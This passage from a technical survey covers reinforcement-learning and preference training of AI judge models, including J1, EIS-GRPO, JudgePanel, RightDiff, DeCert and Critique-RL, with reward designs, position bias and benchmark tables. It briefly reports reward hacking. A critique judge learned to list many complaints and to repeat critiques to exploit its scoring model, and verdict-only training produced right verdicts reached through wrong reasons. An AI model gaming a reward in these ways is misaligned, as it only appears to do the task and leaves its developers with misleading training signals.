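Whitehouse and colleagues, at Meta, trained J1 with GRPO on the 22,000 synthetic answer pairs described earlier. The better answer in each pair is known, so one rule can reward verdicts on both chatbot conversations and mathematics problems. They started from instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and from Qwen3-32B, without first fine-tuning them on example judgments.

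The judge is instructed to set out its criteria, compare the answers in detail and write a reference answer when that would help, without being influenced by the order or length of the answers. It writes five judgments for each input at a temperature of 1.0, and both orders of an answer pair go into the same batch. The main version rewards only the verdict, not the critique. Most of the judges that compared answers settled at around 500 tokens of reasoning.

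On PPE Correctness, training raised single-order accuracy from 54.7% to 59.2% for the 8-billion-parameter judge, from 65.7% to 72.9% for the 70-billion-parameter judge and from 66.5% to 74.6% for the Qwen judge. The smallest judge improved by 9.3 points on broad knowledge questions and 7.1 points on mathematics, but by only 1.2 points at judging whether answers followed precise instructions.

Whitehouse and colleagues varied the method with the 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column averages six tests with equal weight, including two not shown here.

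| Version | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for a correct verdict | 59.2 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 | 61.5 |
| With a penalty for wrong verdicts | 59.1 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| With a format reward | 58.3 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 60.9 |
| Instructions to plan first | 58.9 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 61.7 |
| Scores for both answers instead of a verdict | 59.7 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 46.3 | 61.1 |
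| No KL penalty | 59.4 | 42.9 | 69.8 | 48.3 | 60.9 |
| With a bonus for more varied output | 58.9 | 39.4 | 71.7 | 42.4 | 59.3 |

Neither the penalty nor the format reward helped overall, and under GRPO's formula the penalty should make no difference. Changing the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1 doubles both each reward's distance from the group average and the standard deviation it is divided by, so the advantages stay the same. The two versions can differ systematically only if the rewards treat outputs without a readable verdict differently, or if the software departs from the standard formula.

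The penalty's apparent effects are therefore probably mostly random variation between runs. They include a gain of 2.9 points on JudgeBench and a loss of 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which tests following several constraints and has only 205 answer pairs. Most of the other differences in the table are no larger, so they are weak evidence for choosing one version over another. The version with a bonus for varied output has the lowest average, and Whitehouse and colleagues say the bonus made the judge's writing longer and more repetitive.

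They tried several KL penalty strengths and set β to 0.01 for the small judge. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, they set β to 0 to encourage exploration.

### Position bias

The verdict reward may fail to correct position bias even when the training data contains both orders. A judge that always chooses the solution to the prism problem that comes first is right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other. GRPO normally uses a separate group for each order, so the rewards within each group are equal. Every advantage is therefore zero, and training on this answer pair does not correct the bias.

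Whitehouse and colleagues tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders of the two answers. This can help because it encourages correct verdicts most strongly in the order where the judge does badly. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, and training matches each judgment with one from the other order. A correct verdict when the better answer comes first earns the reward only 40% of the time, because the matching verdict must be correct too. A correct verdict when the better answer comes second earns it 90% of the time.

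The disadvantage is that many correct verdicts receive no reward because the matching judgment was wrong. A judge that always chose the first answer would never receive the reward, so it would still learn nothing.

With the consistency reward, the 8-billion-parameter judge's position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share of pairs on which its verdict flipped when the answers were swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share it got wrong in both orders therefore rose by about 3 points. Some flips became consistently right verdicts and others consistently wrong ones. Single-order accuracy fell slightly, so the reward made the judge more consistent but no better at recognizing the better answer.

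Xu, Zhou and colleagues changed how GRPO calculates advantages instead. They had found that judges, including those trained by reinforcement learning, flipped more often on harder tasks, which they took as a sign of guessing. Their method, EIS-GRPO (Equivalent Initial State GRPO), splits a group between the two orders and sums two advantages for each judgment. One compares the judgment with all the others in the group, and the other only with those made in the same order.

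Suppose the biased judge writes four judgments in each order. The average over all eight is 0.5, so the four correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the four wrong ones −1. The comparison within each order still gives an advantage of zero. Training makes choosing the first answer more likely in one order and less likely in the other. The judge can't make both changes by adjusting a general preference for the first answer, so it has to take into account which solution is in which place.

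Xu, Zhou and colleagues include the comparison within each order because using only the combined comparison can lower performance. They report that their 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% on a set of reasoning tests and came close to 32-billion-parameter judges trained by reinforcement learning. EIS-GRPO needs no more judgments than ordinary GRPO because it divides the same number between the two orders.

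*MJ1* (2026) describes a judge of images and text that combines both ideas. The judge receives separate rewards for correctness and consistency, and training compares judgments from both orders against one shared average. To save computation after the swap, the judge resumes from an intermediate point in its reasoning and rewrites only its evaluation and scores.

### Scoring each answer separately

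Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time, using only labels on pairs of answers, so they did not need a correct score for every answer.

They split each answer pair into two inputs, each with the prompt and one of the answers. The judge writes a critique of each answer and scores the answer from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1. A program then compares the scores and gives both judgments a reward of 1 if the better answer scored higher, and 0 otherwise. For the prism problem, scores of 7.5 for answer 1 and 6.0 for answer 2 would earn the reward, while 8.0 for both would not.

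This reward depends only on which score is higher. Scores of 9 and 8 earn the same reward as scores of 3 and 2, so nothing in training makes an 8 mean the same thing for two different prompts. A good critique can also go unrewarded. If the judge sensibly scores answer 1 at 7.5 but overrates answer 2 at 8.0, it gets no reward for its sound judgment of answer 1.

Ties appear because the pointwise judge scores each answer without seeing the other. It may give two decent answers 8.0 each, whereas a judge reading them side by side would have to choose. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a judge scoring both answers together left larger gaps between the scores of good and bad answers than the pointwise judge did. Training discourages ties because they earn no reward, but some remain.

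The table compares 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness. For pointwise judges, "correct" means the better answer has the higher score. The last column is 100% minus the other two, so it may include a few outputs that the program couldn't read.

| Judge | Correct | Flips or ties | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares answers, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Compares answers, verdict reward | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
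| Compares answers, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |

The trained pointwise judge scored 53.8%, but even the untrained Llama model scored 42.9% when it rated answers separately, almost as high as the best trained judge that compared answers. Much of the pointwise judge's advantage on this measure therefore comes from rating answers separately.

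The main effect of training on the pointwise judge was to reduce ties. The share of pairs it ordered correctly rose by 10.9 percentage points, and the share it ordered wrongly rose by 4.8. Among pairs without a tie, its accuracy improved only from 57.3% to 59.4%, and on JudgeBench it fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. Fewer ties help a judge rank answers, but they aren't good evidence that it understands the answers better.

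A developer can also reduce ties after training by sampling several scores for each answer and averaging them. Averaging 32 samples raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 53.8% to 60.7% for the small pointwise judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Each averaged score takes 32 times as much computation to generate, which may be too much when the judge supplies the reward for training another model.

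Whitehouse and colleagues also trained one judge on both tasks, starting from Qwen3-32B. They report the following results for this judge and for separately trained judges.

| 32-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness | Correct | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on comparing answers | 65.2% | 14.5% |
| Trained on both, tested on comparing answers | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| Trained and tested on separate scores | 69.3% | 13.0% |
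| Trained on both, tested on separate scores | 70.6% | 10.5% |

Training on both tasks improved accuracy in both formats, although flips became slightly more common when the judge compared answers. The combined judge's single-order accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 74.6% for the judge trained only on comparisons and 66.5% for the untrained Qwen model. On JudgeBench, the combined judge scored only 0.6 points higher than the untrained model, a difference of about two answer pairs.

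### Other judges from 2025

DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM and RM-R1 appeared within about two months of J1. All four reward correct preferences between answers, but their training starts differently, and the other three formulate the reward differently from J1.

| Judge | Start | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | Instruction-tuned models, with no supervised stage | 1 for a correct verdict, or for correct verdicts in both orders |
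| DeepSeek-GRM | Supervised fine-tuning on judgments | 1 if the best answer gets the highest score, −1 otherwise |
| JudgeLRM | Instruction-tuned models, with no supervised stage | Points for format, for preferring the right answer and for scores close to reference scores |
| RM-R1 | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from stronger models | 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one |

Within a GRPO group, rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so the rewards for J1's main version and RM-R1 are equivalent. DeepSeek-GRM applies the same test to scores. JudgeLRM's reward contains more information because it also reflects how close the judge's scores are to the reference scores, but the judge then depends on the quality of the reference scores.

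The methods differ more in their supervised stage. This stage can teach a model the format and some useful ways of judging before reinforcement learning, so that early groups are more likely to contain at least one correct judgment. It can also require a lot of data. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM trained on 1.27 million supervised examples and then on 237,000 examples with reinforcement learning, while J1 used only its 22,000 pairs.

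DeepSeek-GRM (27 billion parameters) scored 59.8% on PPE Correctness, and the J1 judge (32 billion) scored 74.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of their synthetic data. But the Qwen model that J1 started from scored 66.5% before any training as a judge, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model.

Early tests of JudgeLRM suggested that reinforcement learning produced better judges than supervised fine-tuning, but Xu, Zhou and colleagues point out that these tests covered only two benchmarks, neither about reasoning. Later tests were less favorable. In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), JudgeLRM's 7-billion-parameter version scored 76.3% on RewardBench and 66.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.8% and 65.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size.

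Qian and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning isn't enough without good supervised training first. J1 is a counterexample, since it improved substantially without a supervised stage. They didn't test J1 because its code and weights weren't public.

### Combining several rewards

JudgePanel, from August 2026, is a 14-billion-parameter judge that writes a discussion among three speakers before giving a verdict. In one training example, five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and the question is how long 20 shirts would take. Both answers being judged are 16 hours. One speaker prefers the answer with the clearer calculation, but another points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so the correct answer is four hours. The discussion ends in a tie because both answers are wrong.

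Several larger models wrote these discussions for answer pairs from Chatbot Arena. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 whose verdict matched the human label and used them first for supervised fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning. The second stage has four rewards:

- The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict. A wrong verdict can still earn up to 0.7 if most of the speakers were right at an earlier stage.
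- The discussion reward favors correct agreement from the start, or a discussion in which a speaker changes position and the verdict is correct.
- The efficiency reward is highest when the speakers are right without needing a discussion. It is −0.3 when discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict.
- The format reward checks that all the required parts are present.

Adding the verdict and format rewards before calculating GRPO's advantages can hide important differences between judgments. Suppose a correct verdict and a correct format are each worth 1 point. If one judgment has only the correct verdict and another in the same group has only the correct format, both total 1 and get the same advantage.

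JudgePanel uses GDPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them. In the example, the advantages for the verdict are +0.58 and −1.73, and those for the format are +1 and −1. The judgment with the correct verdict now totals −0.42 (0.58 − 1), and the one with the wrong verdict totals −0.73 (−1.73 + 1). GDPO then rescales the totals over the whole batch.

*AdaGuard* (2026) uses GDPO to train a judge that checks text against safety policies, so that format scores can't outweigh correct verdicts just because they vary more. But calculating the format and verdict advantages separately can also exaggerate small faults. If seven of eight judgments have the right format, the eighth gets a format advantage of −2.65, which is a larger penalty than the −1.73 for a wrong verdict in the example above, so developers still have to give the verdict enough weight.

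JudgePanel adjusts the weight of each reward during training. Each reward has a target, and its weight rises when the batch average is below the target and falls more slowly when the average is above it. The outcome reward starts with a weight of 5 and a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.75, its weight rises to 5.35 at the next update. JudgePanel keeps the outcome weight between 3 and 10 and the others between 1 and 4.

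| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-14B | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Then GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Then GRPO, adjusted weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Then GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| Then GDPO, adjusted weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the full method added 1.8 points on RewardBench and 3.8 on RM-Bench, and took about 22 hours, compared with 2 for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with plain GRPO and fixed weights lowered the RewardBench score. This suggests that a poor combination of rewards can be worse than stopping after supervised fine-tuning, although these appear to be single runs.

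When Qian and colleagues removed any one of the discussion, efficiency and format rewards, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on both tests. They didn't train a version with only the verdict reward, so the results don't show whether the four rewards together are better than the simple rule used for J1.

Their evidence that the discussions are useful is also mixed. When a speaker changed position, the final verdict was correct 91.0% of the time on RewardBench, which they compare with a random baseline of about 50%. But the judge was right on 91.3% of all pairs, so verdicts were no more accurate than usual after a change of position. Pairs that cause disagreement are probably harder, though, which may hide some benefit.

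JudgePanel was right in both orders on 68.0% of pairs in a larger, 620-pair version of JudgeBench. Skywork-Critic-70B scored 54.7%, the highest of the five other models for which Qian and colleagues report this measure. The RM-Bench results need checking, because JudgePanel's reported accuracy is 89.5% in both orders but only 87.5% in the ordinary test. A judge can't be right in both orders more often than in one of them on the same pairs. The calculations leave out unreadable outputs, so the two figures may cover different pairs.

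### Rewards without known labels

Reinforcement learning can also reward a judge for verdicts that agree with its own simpler judgments. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) considers judges that must apply a set of rules. A judge may find that a text satisfies each rule when asked about them separately, then contradict those judgments in its verdict on the whole set. The method uses GRPO to reward verdicts on the full set that agree with the original model's judgments of the individual rules.

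On held-out examples, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on full sets of rules but only 3.7% of its judgments of single rules, so it became more consistent mainly by changing the harder verdicts. This training needs no human labels for the verdicts, but it assumes the judgments of single rules are right. If the original model misreads a rule, the reward trains the judge to repeat that mistake when it applies the whole set.

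## Training for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts

The verdict reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a careful judgment. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B gives about five minutes because of a unit conversion error. Two judgments sampled from Qwen3-8B both choose A, so both would earn the full verdict reward. One identifies the conversion error, but the other accepts "about 5 minutes" as factually correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation.

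### How often the reasons are wrong

Wang and colleagues, whose paper contains the French Revolution example, measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences between answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. The paper's introduction gives a range of 20 to 30%, but two of these three figures are higher. Models solving MATH problems, which have many possible results, very rarely reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

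These figures depend on what counts as a flawed critique, which Gemini 2.5 Pro determined by comparing the main points of each critique with those of the human one. Its results matched Wang and colleagues' own labels on 92% of the 49 critiques they had labeled. But a judge's critique can fail the comparison because it includes a real fault the human missed, so the true rates of flawed critiques may be somewhat lower.

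Training on verdicts alone seems to make a model's reasons less sound. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example judgments and then trained it with GRPO on verdicts. On pairs from HelpSteer3, its accuracy barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the rate of correct verdicts without the expected reasons rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also found that judges' reasons agreed less with people's reasons after training on verdicts alone. A GRPO reward that combined correct verdicts with agreement on reasons reversed the decline and raised agreement from 25% to 37%.

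### Agreement with human critiques

Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the verdict reward when the judge's critique makes the same main points as a human critique. A wrong verdict gets 0, a right verdict gets 1, and a right verdict with a matching critique gets 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1. A critique matches if the harmonic mean of its precision and recall against the human's main points is above 0.5.

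The table shows how the bonus changes GRPO's advantages when λ is 0.5 and six of eight judgments have the right verdict, three of those six with a matching critique.

| Judgment | Number in group | Advantage with the verdict reward | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching critique | 3 | +0.58 | +0.96 |
| Right verdict, other critique | 3 | +0.58 | +0.11 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | −1.73 | −1.61 |

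If all eight verdicts were right, the verdict reward alone would give the judge no training signal. If four of the judgments also earned the bonus for matching critiques, their advantages would be +1 and the others' would be −1. Training would then make correct verdicts with poor reasons less likely.

Scoring a critique is much easier with a human critique for comparison. GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound for 49% of the 49 test critiques without a human critique, compared with 86% when it could compare the main points of the two. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for training because Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than seven times as much per token.

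Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the answer pair and the judge's critique. They trained it on HelpSteer3 and used it to supply the bonus for other data. MetaRM has to keep training alongside the judge, because a frozen copy became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. Leaving out the bonus wherever there was no human critique worked worse than using the verdict reward alone for all the data.

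They trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter judges on 164,000 answer pairs. To isolate the effect of the bonus, they trained another 7-billion-parameter judge on the same data with the verdict reward alone. The judge trained with the bonus scored higher on all seven tests, but by an average of only 1.9 points (63.4% against 61.6%). The paper reports its average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores listed. The bonus lengthened each training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for the larger one, and the calls to GPT-5-mini cost extra.

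The advantage looked larger when Wang and colleagues used each of the two small judges as the reward for training another model. Answers from the model trained with the bonus judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four graders, and were shorter. All four graders favored that model, but the comparison covers only one training run with each judge.

The bonus also gave the judge new ways to exploit the reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to list many complaints. With the combined measure, it eventually began repeating the same critique, so they had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

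### Finding the differences that decide

Two answers can differ in many ways that don't affect which is better. RightDiff, the judge trained by Chen and colleagues, therefore starts by listing the differences between the answers, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. A calculation mistake is material, but length and formatting usually are not. The judge turns the material differences into criteria, checks both answers against each criterion, and gives its verdict.

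The training examples come from a much larger teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. When it writes the criteria, the teacher is given the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers, which makes it harder to invent criteria that justify a choice it has already made. Chen and colleagues keep an example only if the teacher's verdict matches the known label and its quotations appear in the answers. The teacher's material differences and criteria then serve as reference points for reinforcement learning.

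The judge first trains on 50,000 of these examples by supervised fine-tuning, then on 5,000 harder answer pairs with GRPO. The reward is

verdict reward × (sum of match scores / number of reference points)

Another model matches the judge's claims to the reference points, giving each match a score from 0 to 1. Each claim can match only one point, so a vague remark can't get credit for several. If there are four reference points, only the judge's first four claims count. If two of those claims score 1, one scores 0.5 and one matches nothing, the reward is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63, provided the verdict is right. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0.

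Chen and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives, all starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts without the expected reasons | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict reward only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and match scores added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
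| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Full RightDiff reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

The judge trained with the full reward scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained with the verdict reward on RM-Bench, which contains distracting differences in style, but only 0.7 points higher on RewardBench. This pattern would be expected if judges trained on verdicts alone rely on superficial cues. The fall in unsupported verdicts is weaker evidence, because the measure checks whether the judge matches the reference points it was trained to match. Because a model wrote those points, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that people would find the reasons convincing.

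RightDiff needs no human critiques, but it needs a 397-billion-parameter teacher to annotate about 109,000 answer pairs and another model to check every judgment during reinforcement learning. The trained judge also has to write out all four stages whenever it compares two answers.

### Checking the grounds without a reference

A critique can be sound without resembling the reference critique, and it can resemble the reference while making false claims. Sun and colleagues therefore score a judgment's reasons directly. Their method, DeCert, treats the critique as a "decision certificate", an argument that should justify the verdict, and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

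- Soundness measures whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the critique addresses. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six such issues without seeing the judgment.
- Decision support measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support uses fixed weights for each criterion. For science questions, these are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judgment chooses A but establishes only that A is better on the first two criteria. Those add 0.65, and the method counts the other two against A, subtracting 0.35. The margin of 0.30 gives a score of (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65. If the judgment had established only that A was more correct, the score would be 0.40.

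The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. The two judgments of the light problem score as follows.

| Judgment choosing A | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the conversion error | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Accepts "about 5 minutes" as correct | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Sun and colleagues then use these scores to make judgment pairs for DPO. They sample eight judgments of each answer pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, they use the best judgment with a right verdict as the preferred one and the worst with a wrong verdict as the rejected one. When all the verdicts are right, they pair the judgments with the best and worst reasons if the scores differ by more than 0.25. The two judgments of the light problem would qualify.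 About 3,000 of the 8,000 judgment pairs are of this kind, and a filter that checks only verdicts would produce none of them.

DeCert was tested on 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen judges trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They were compared with judges whose training examples came from the same data but were selected by verdict alone. DeCert raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen. Position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 3.5 and 3.7 points, but these gains amount to about a dozen pairs each and could be due to chance.

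There is also evidence that the reasons improved. On a test that compares judges' reasons with human checklists, DeCert scored 0.262, compared with 0.221 when it was trained without the pairs in which both verdicts were right. DeCert never trained on human reasons, so this test is a more independent check than its own scores. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. The Llama judge's critique reflected the change in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%.

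The scoring is less reliable than these results might suggest. On 500 examples annotated by people, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the important issues, and 32% of the issues it listed matched the human annotations. The larger GPT-4o found hardly any more. A critique can therefore lose credit for missing an issue that people wouldn't consider important.

The results also varied greatly with how Sun and colleagues combined the three scores. The Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench was 52.9% with the geometric mean but 43.0% with an ordinary average, which was lower than the 46.7% from training on verdicts alone. Yet the two averages were almost equally good at detecting flaws that the researchers had planted in critiques, so it is hard to attribute the size of the gap to the quality of the scores. Some of the gap may be random variation between training runs.

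DeCert is fairly cheap because it scores each judgment only once, before training. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and the training ran on four GPUs.

### Rewarding what a critique achieves

A critic can also be rewarded based on the results of using its critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program and another model revises the program. The method, CTRL, starts with supervised fine-tuning on critiques written with access to the results of running the program, then uses reinforcement learning to reward critiques that lead to correct revisions. People don't have to write or rate any critiques, and the trained critic needs only the task and the program.

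Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, applied this idea to mathematics and found that critics rewarded only for successful revisions remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. To see why, suppose a model, the solver, answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. A critic that approves every answer leaves 60 right. A critic that objects to every answer also leaves 60 right if the solver responds by fixing 10 wrong answers and spoiling 10 right ones. Both critics earn the same average reward, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones.

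Xi and colleagues tried two other rewards based on revision. One subtracts 1 if the original answer was right. The critic can't affect whether it was, so the subtraction doesn't change which of several critiques of an answer scores best. Critics trained with this reward still became too reluctant to object. The other reward gives 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a right one intact. In the example, the critic that approves everything would earn 12 points and the one that objects to everything would earn 20. Critics trained with this reward did become too aggressive.

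Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages, after supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 critiques:

1. The critic says whether the solver's answer is right and earns the verdict reward.
2. The critic earns a reward when the revised answer is right, plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the original. A KL penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

Both stages use RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. RLOO's baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples. The solver doesn't change during this training. The paper gives the weight of the verdict reward in the second stage as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results were not sensitive to this weight.

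The table shows results for solvers and critics with 7 billion parameters. The repeated fine-tuning trains the critic on its own critiques that led to correct revisions. Retroformer is an earlier method that rewards successful revisions. The CTRL critic here is Xi and colleagues' version for mathematics.

| Critic | MATH accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts on MATH | Average accuracy on three tests |
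|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 61.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.8% | 67.6% | 63.4% |
| Repeated fine-tuning | 54.1% | 69.7% | 64.2% |
| Retroformer (PPO) | 52.3% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| CTRL (GRPO) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Critique-RL (RLOO) | 58.4% | 85.2% | 70.6% |

The paper emphasizes a gain of 9.0 points over having no critic. The gain is 7.3 points over supervised fine-tuning and 3.9 over CTRL. The advantage over CTRL probably comes more from the verdict reward than from the choice between RLOO and GRPO. When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage of training a 3-billion-parameter critic, correct verdicts on MATH fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy after revision by only 1 point on MATH, so having a verdict reward may matter more than giving it a separate stage.

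A stronger solver, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered 21.4% of the problems in TheoremQA correctly, so a critic could give correct verdicts on 21.4% of its answers by approving them all, or on 78.6% by rejecting them all. The 7-billion-parameter critics other than Critique-RL were correct on only 21 to 23%. Critique-RL was correct on 46.6%, and its critiques raised the solver's accuracy by only 2.1 points.

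Developers could also train the solver itself instead of a critic. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter solver trained directly by reinforcement learning reached 49.8%. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5%, and an ordinary solver with a Critique-RL critic reached 58.4%. The lead over SCoRe is small, and Xi and colleagues report the best results from their critic's training, which may overstate its performance. Using a critic also takes three steps: an answer, a critique and a revision. But the directly trained solver reached only 56.8% even when it wrote 12 answers and took the most common result. A separate critic can also work with other solvers.

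### The signal and the algorithm

A developer can choose what to reward independently of how the critic learns from it. The methods in this section combine these two choices in different ways.

| Work | What it scores besides the verdict | Where the score comes from | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Agreement with human critiques | Human critiques and MetaRM | GRPO |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Agreement with human reasons | Human reasons | GRPO |
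| Chen and colleagues | Decisive differences | A teacher model's reference points | Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO |
| Sun and colleagues | Soundness, coverage and decision support | Models that check the critique | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
| *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* | Success of the revision | Running the revised program | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
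| Xi and colleagues | Success of the revision | Known results | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLOO |

Most of these scores would work with another algorithm. A developer could use DeCert's scores as a reward in GRPO, or build DPO pairs by sampling several critiques of an answer and checking which ones lead to correct revisions. The 8-billion-parameter DeCert and RightDiff judges both started from Qwen3-8B and scored almost the same on RM-Bench, at 76.2% and 76.1%. That doesn't show that DPO and GRPO are equally good, because the judges also differed in their training data and in how their reasons were scored.

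The algorithm affects how much scoring is needed and how easily the critic can exploit it. Sun and colleagues used DPO on stored judgments, so they had to score about 96,000 judgments only once, and the judge could not adapt its writing to the scoring models. In reinforcement learning, scoring continues throughout training, and the critic can learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring, as Wang and colleagues' judge did when it began repeating its critiques.

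## Direct preference training and reinforcement learning on the same data

To find out whether DPO or GRPO trains a better judge, a developer has to compare judges that differ in nothing else.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should use the same starting model, labeled answer pairs, prompt, amount of computation and rule for choosing the final version of the judge. If any of these differ, they can cause a difference in performance that looks like the effect of the algorithm.

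Computation is the hardest of these to equalize, because DPO trains on stored judgments while GRPO generates new ones during training. A developer could match the number of judgments, the number of updates or the GPU-hours, and the choice might affect which method performs better. If DPO needs only a tenth of the computation, it is worth testing whether DPO improves when given the rest, for example through more rounds with fresh judgments.

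DPO and reinforcement learning also train on different examples when they start from the same labeled pairs, because for DPO researchers must choose which model writes the judgments, how many to sample and how to pair them. Any experiment therefore compares one way of building judgment pairs with one choice of reward.

### The Think-J experiment

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) trained judges from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both DPO and GRPO, using the same human preference labels from HelpSteer2-Preference for each method.

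Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 707 judgments written by DeepSeek-R1. To select the answer pairs to be judged, Huang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from a carefully checked public dataset, had a model judge each one three times, and kept the 1,496 it got wrong at least once. Removing similar prompts and doubtful labels left 707 pairs.

R1's judgments contain long reasoning followed by a short explanation, and Huang and colleagues kept only the explanation. In one example, the task is to summarize a text in three words. The text is about a budding photographer who wants a career taking creative photos, and the two answers are "Find creative photos" and "Pictures capture moments". R1 reasons about both at length, then briefly explains that the first is better because it keeps the idea of creativity.

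The judgment pairs for DPO came from the judge and a helper model. The helper was trained on the same 707 examples, but with the verdict included in the prompt, so it learned to write a critique for any given verdict. The judge then evaluated each new answer pair. If its verdict was right, the helper wrote a judgment for the wrong verdict, which became the rejected example. If the judge was wrong, the helper wrote the preferred example, a judgment for the right verdict. Like Con-J's hints, this method produces a judgment pair even when the answer pair is very easy or very hard.

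One weakness is that the two judgments in a pair come from different models. If the judge evaluates 75% of the answer pairs correctly, the helper writes 75% of the rejected judgments and 25% of the preferred ones, so the judge could reduce its loss by avoiding the helper's style. The helper still seems to have been useful. With its pairs, the Llama judge scored 83.2% on RewardBench and the Qwen judge 83.3%, compared with 81.2% and 81.7% for pairs made by sampling alone. Removing the supervised term from the DPO loss lowered the Llama judge's score to 81.2% and the Qwen judge's to 82.5%.

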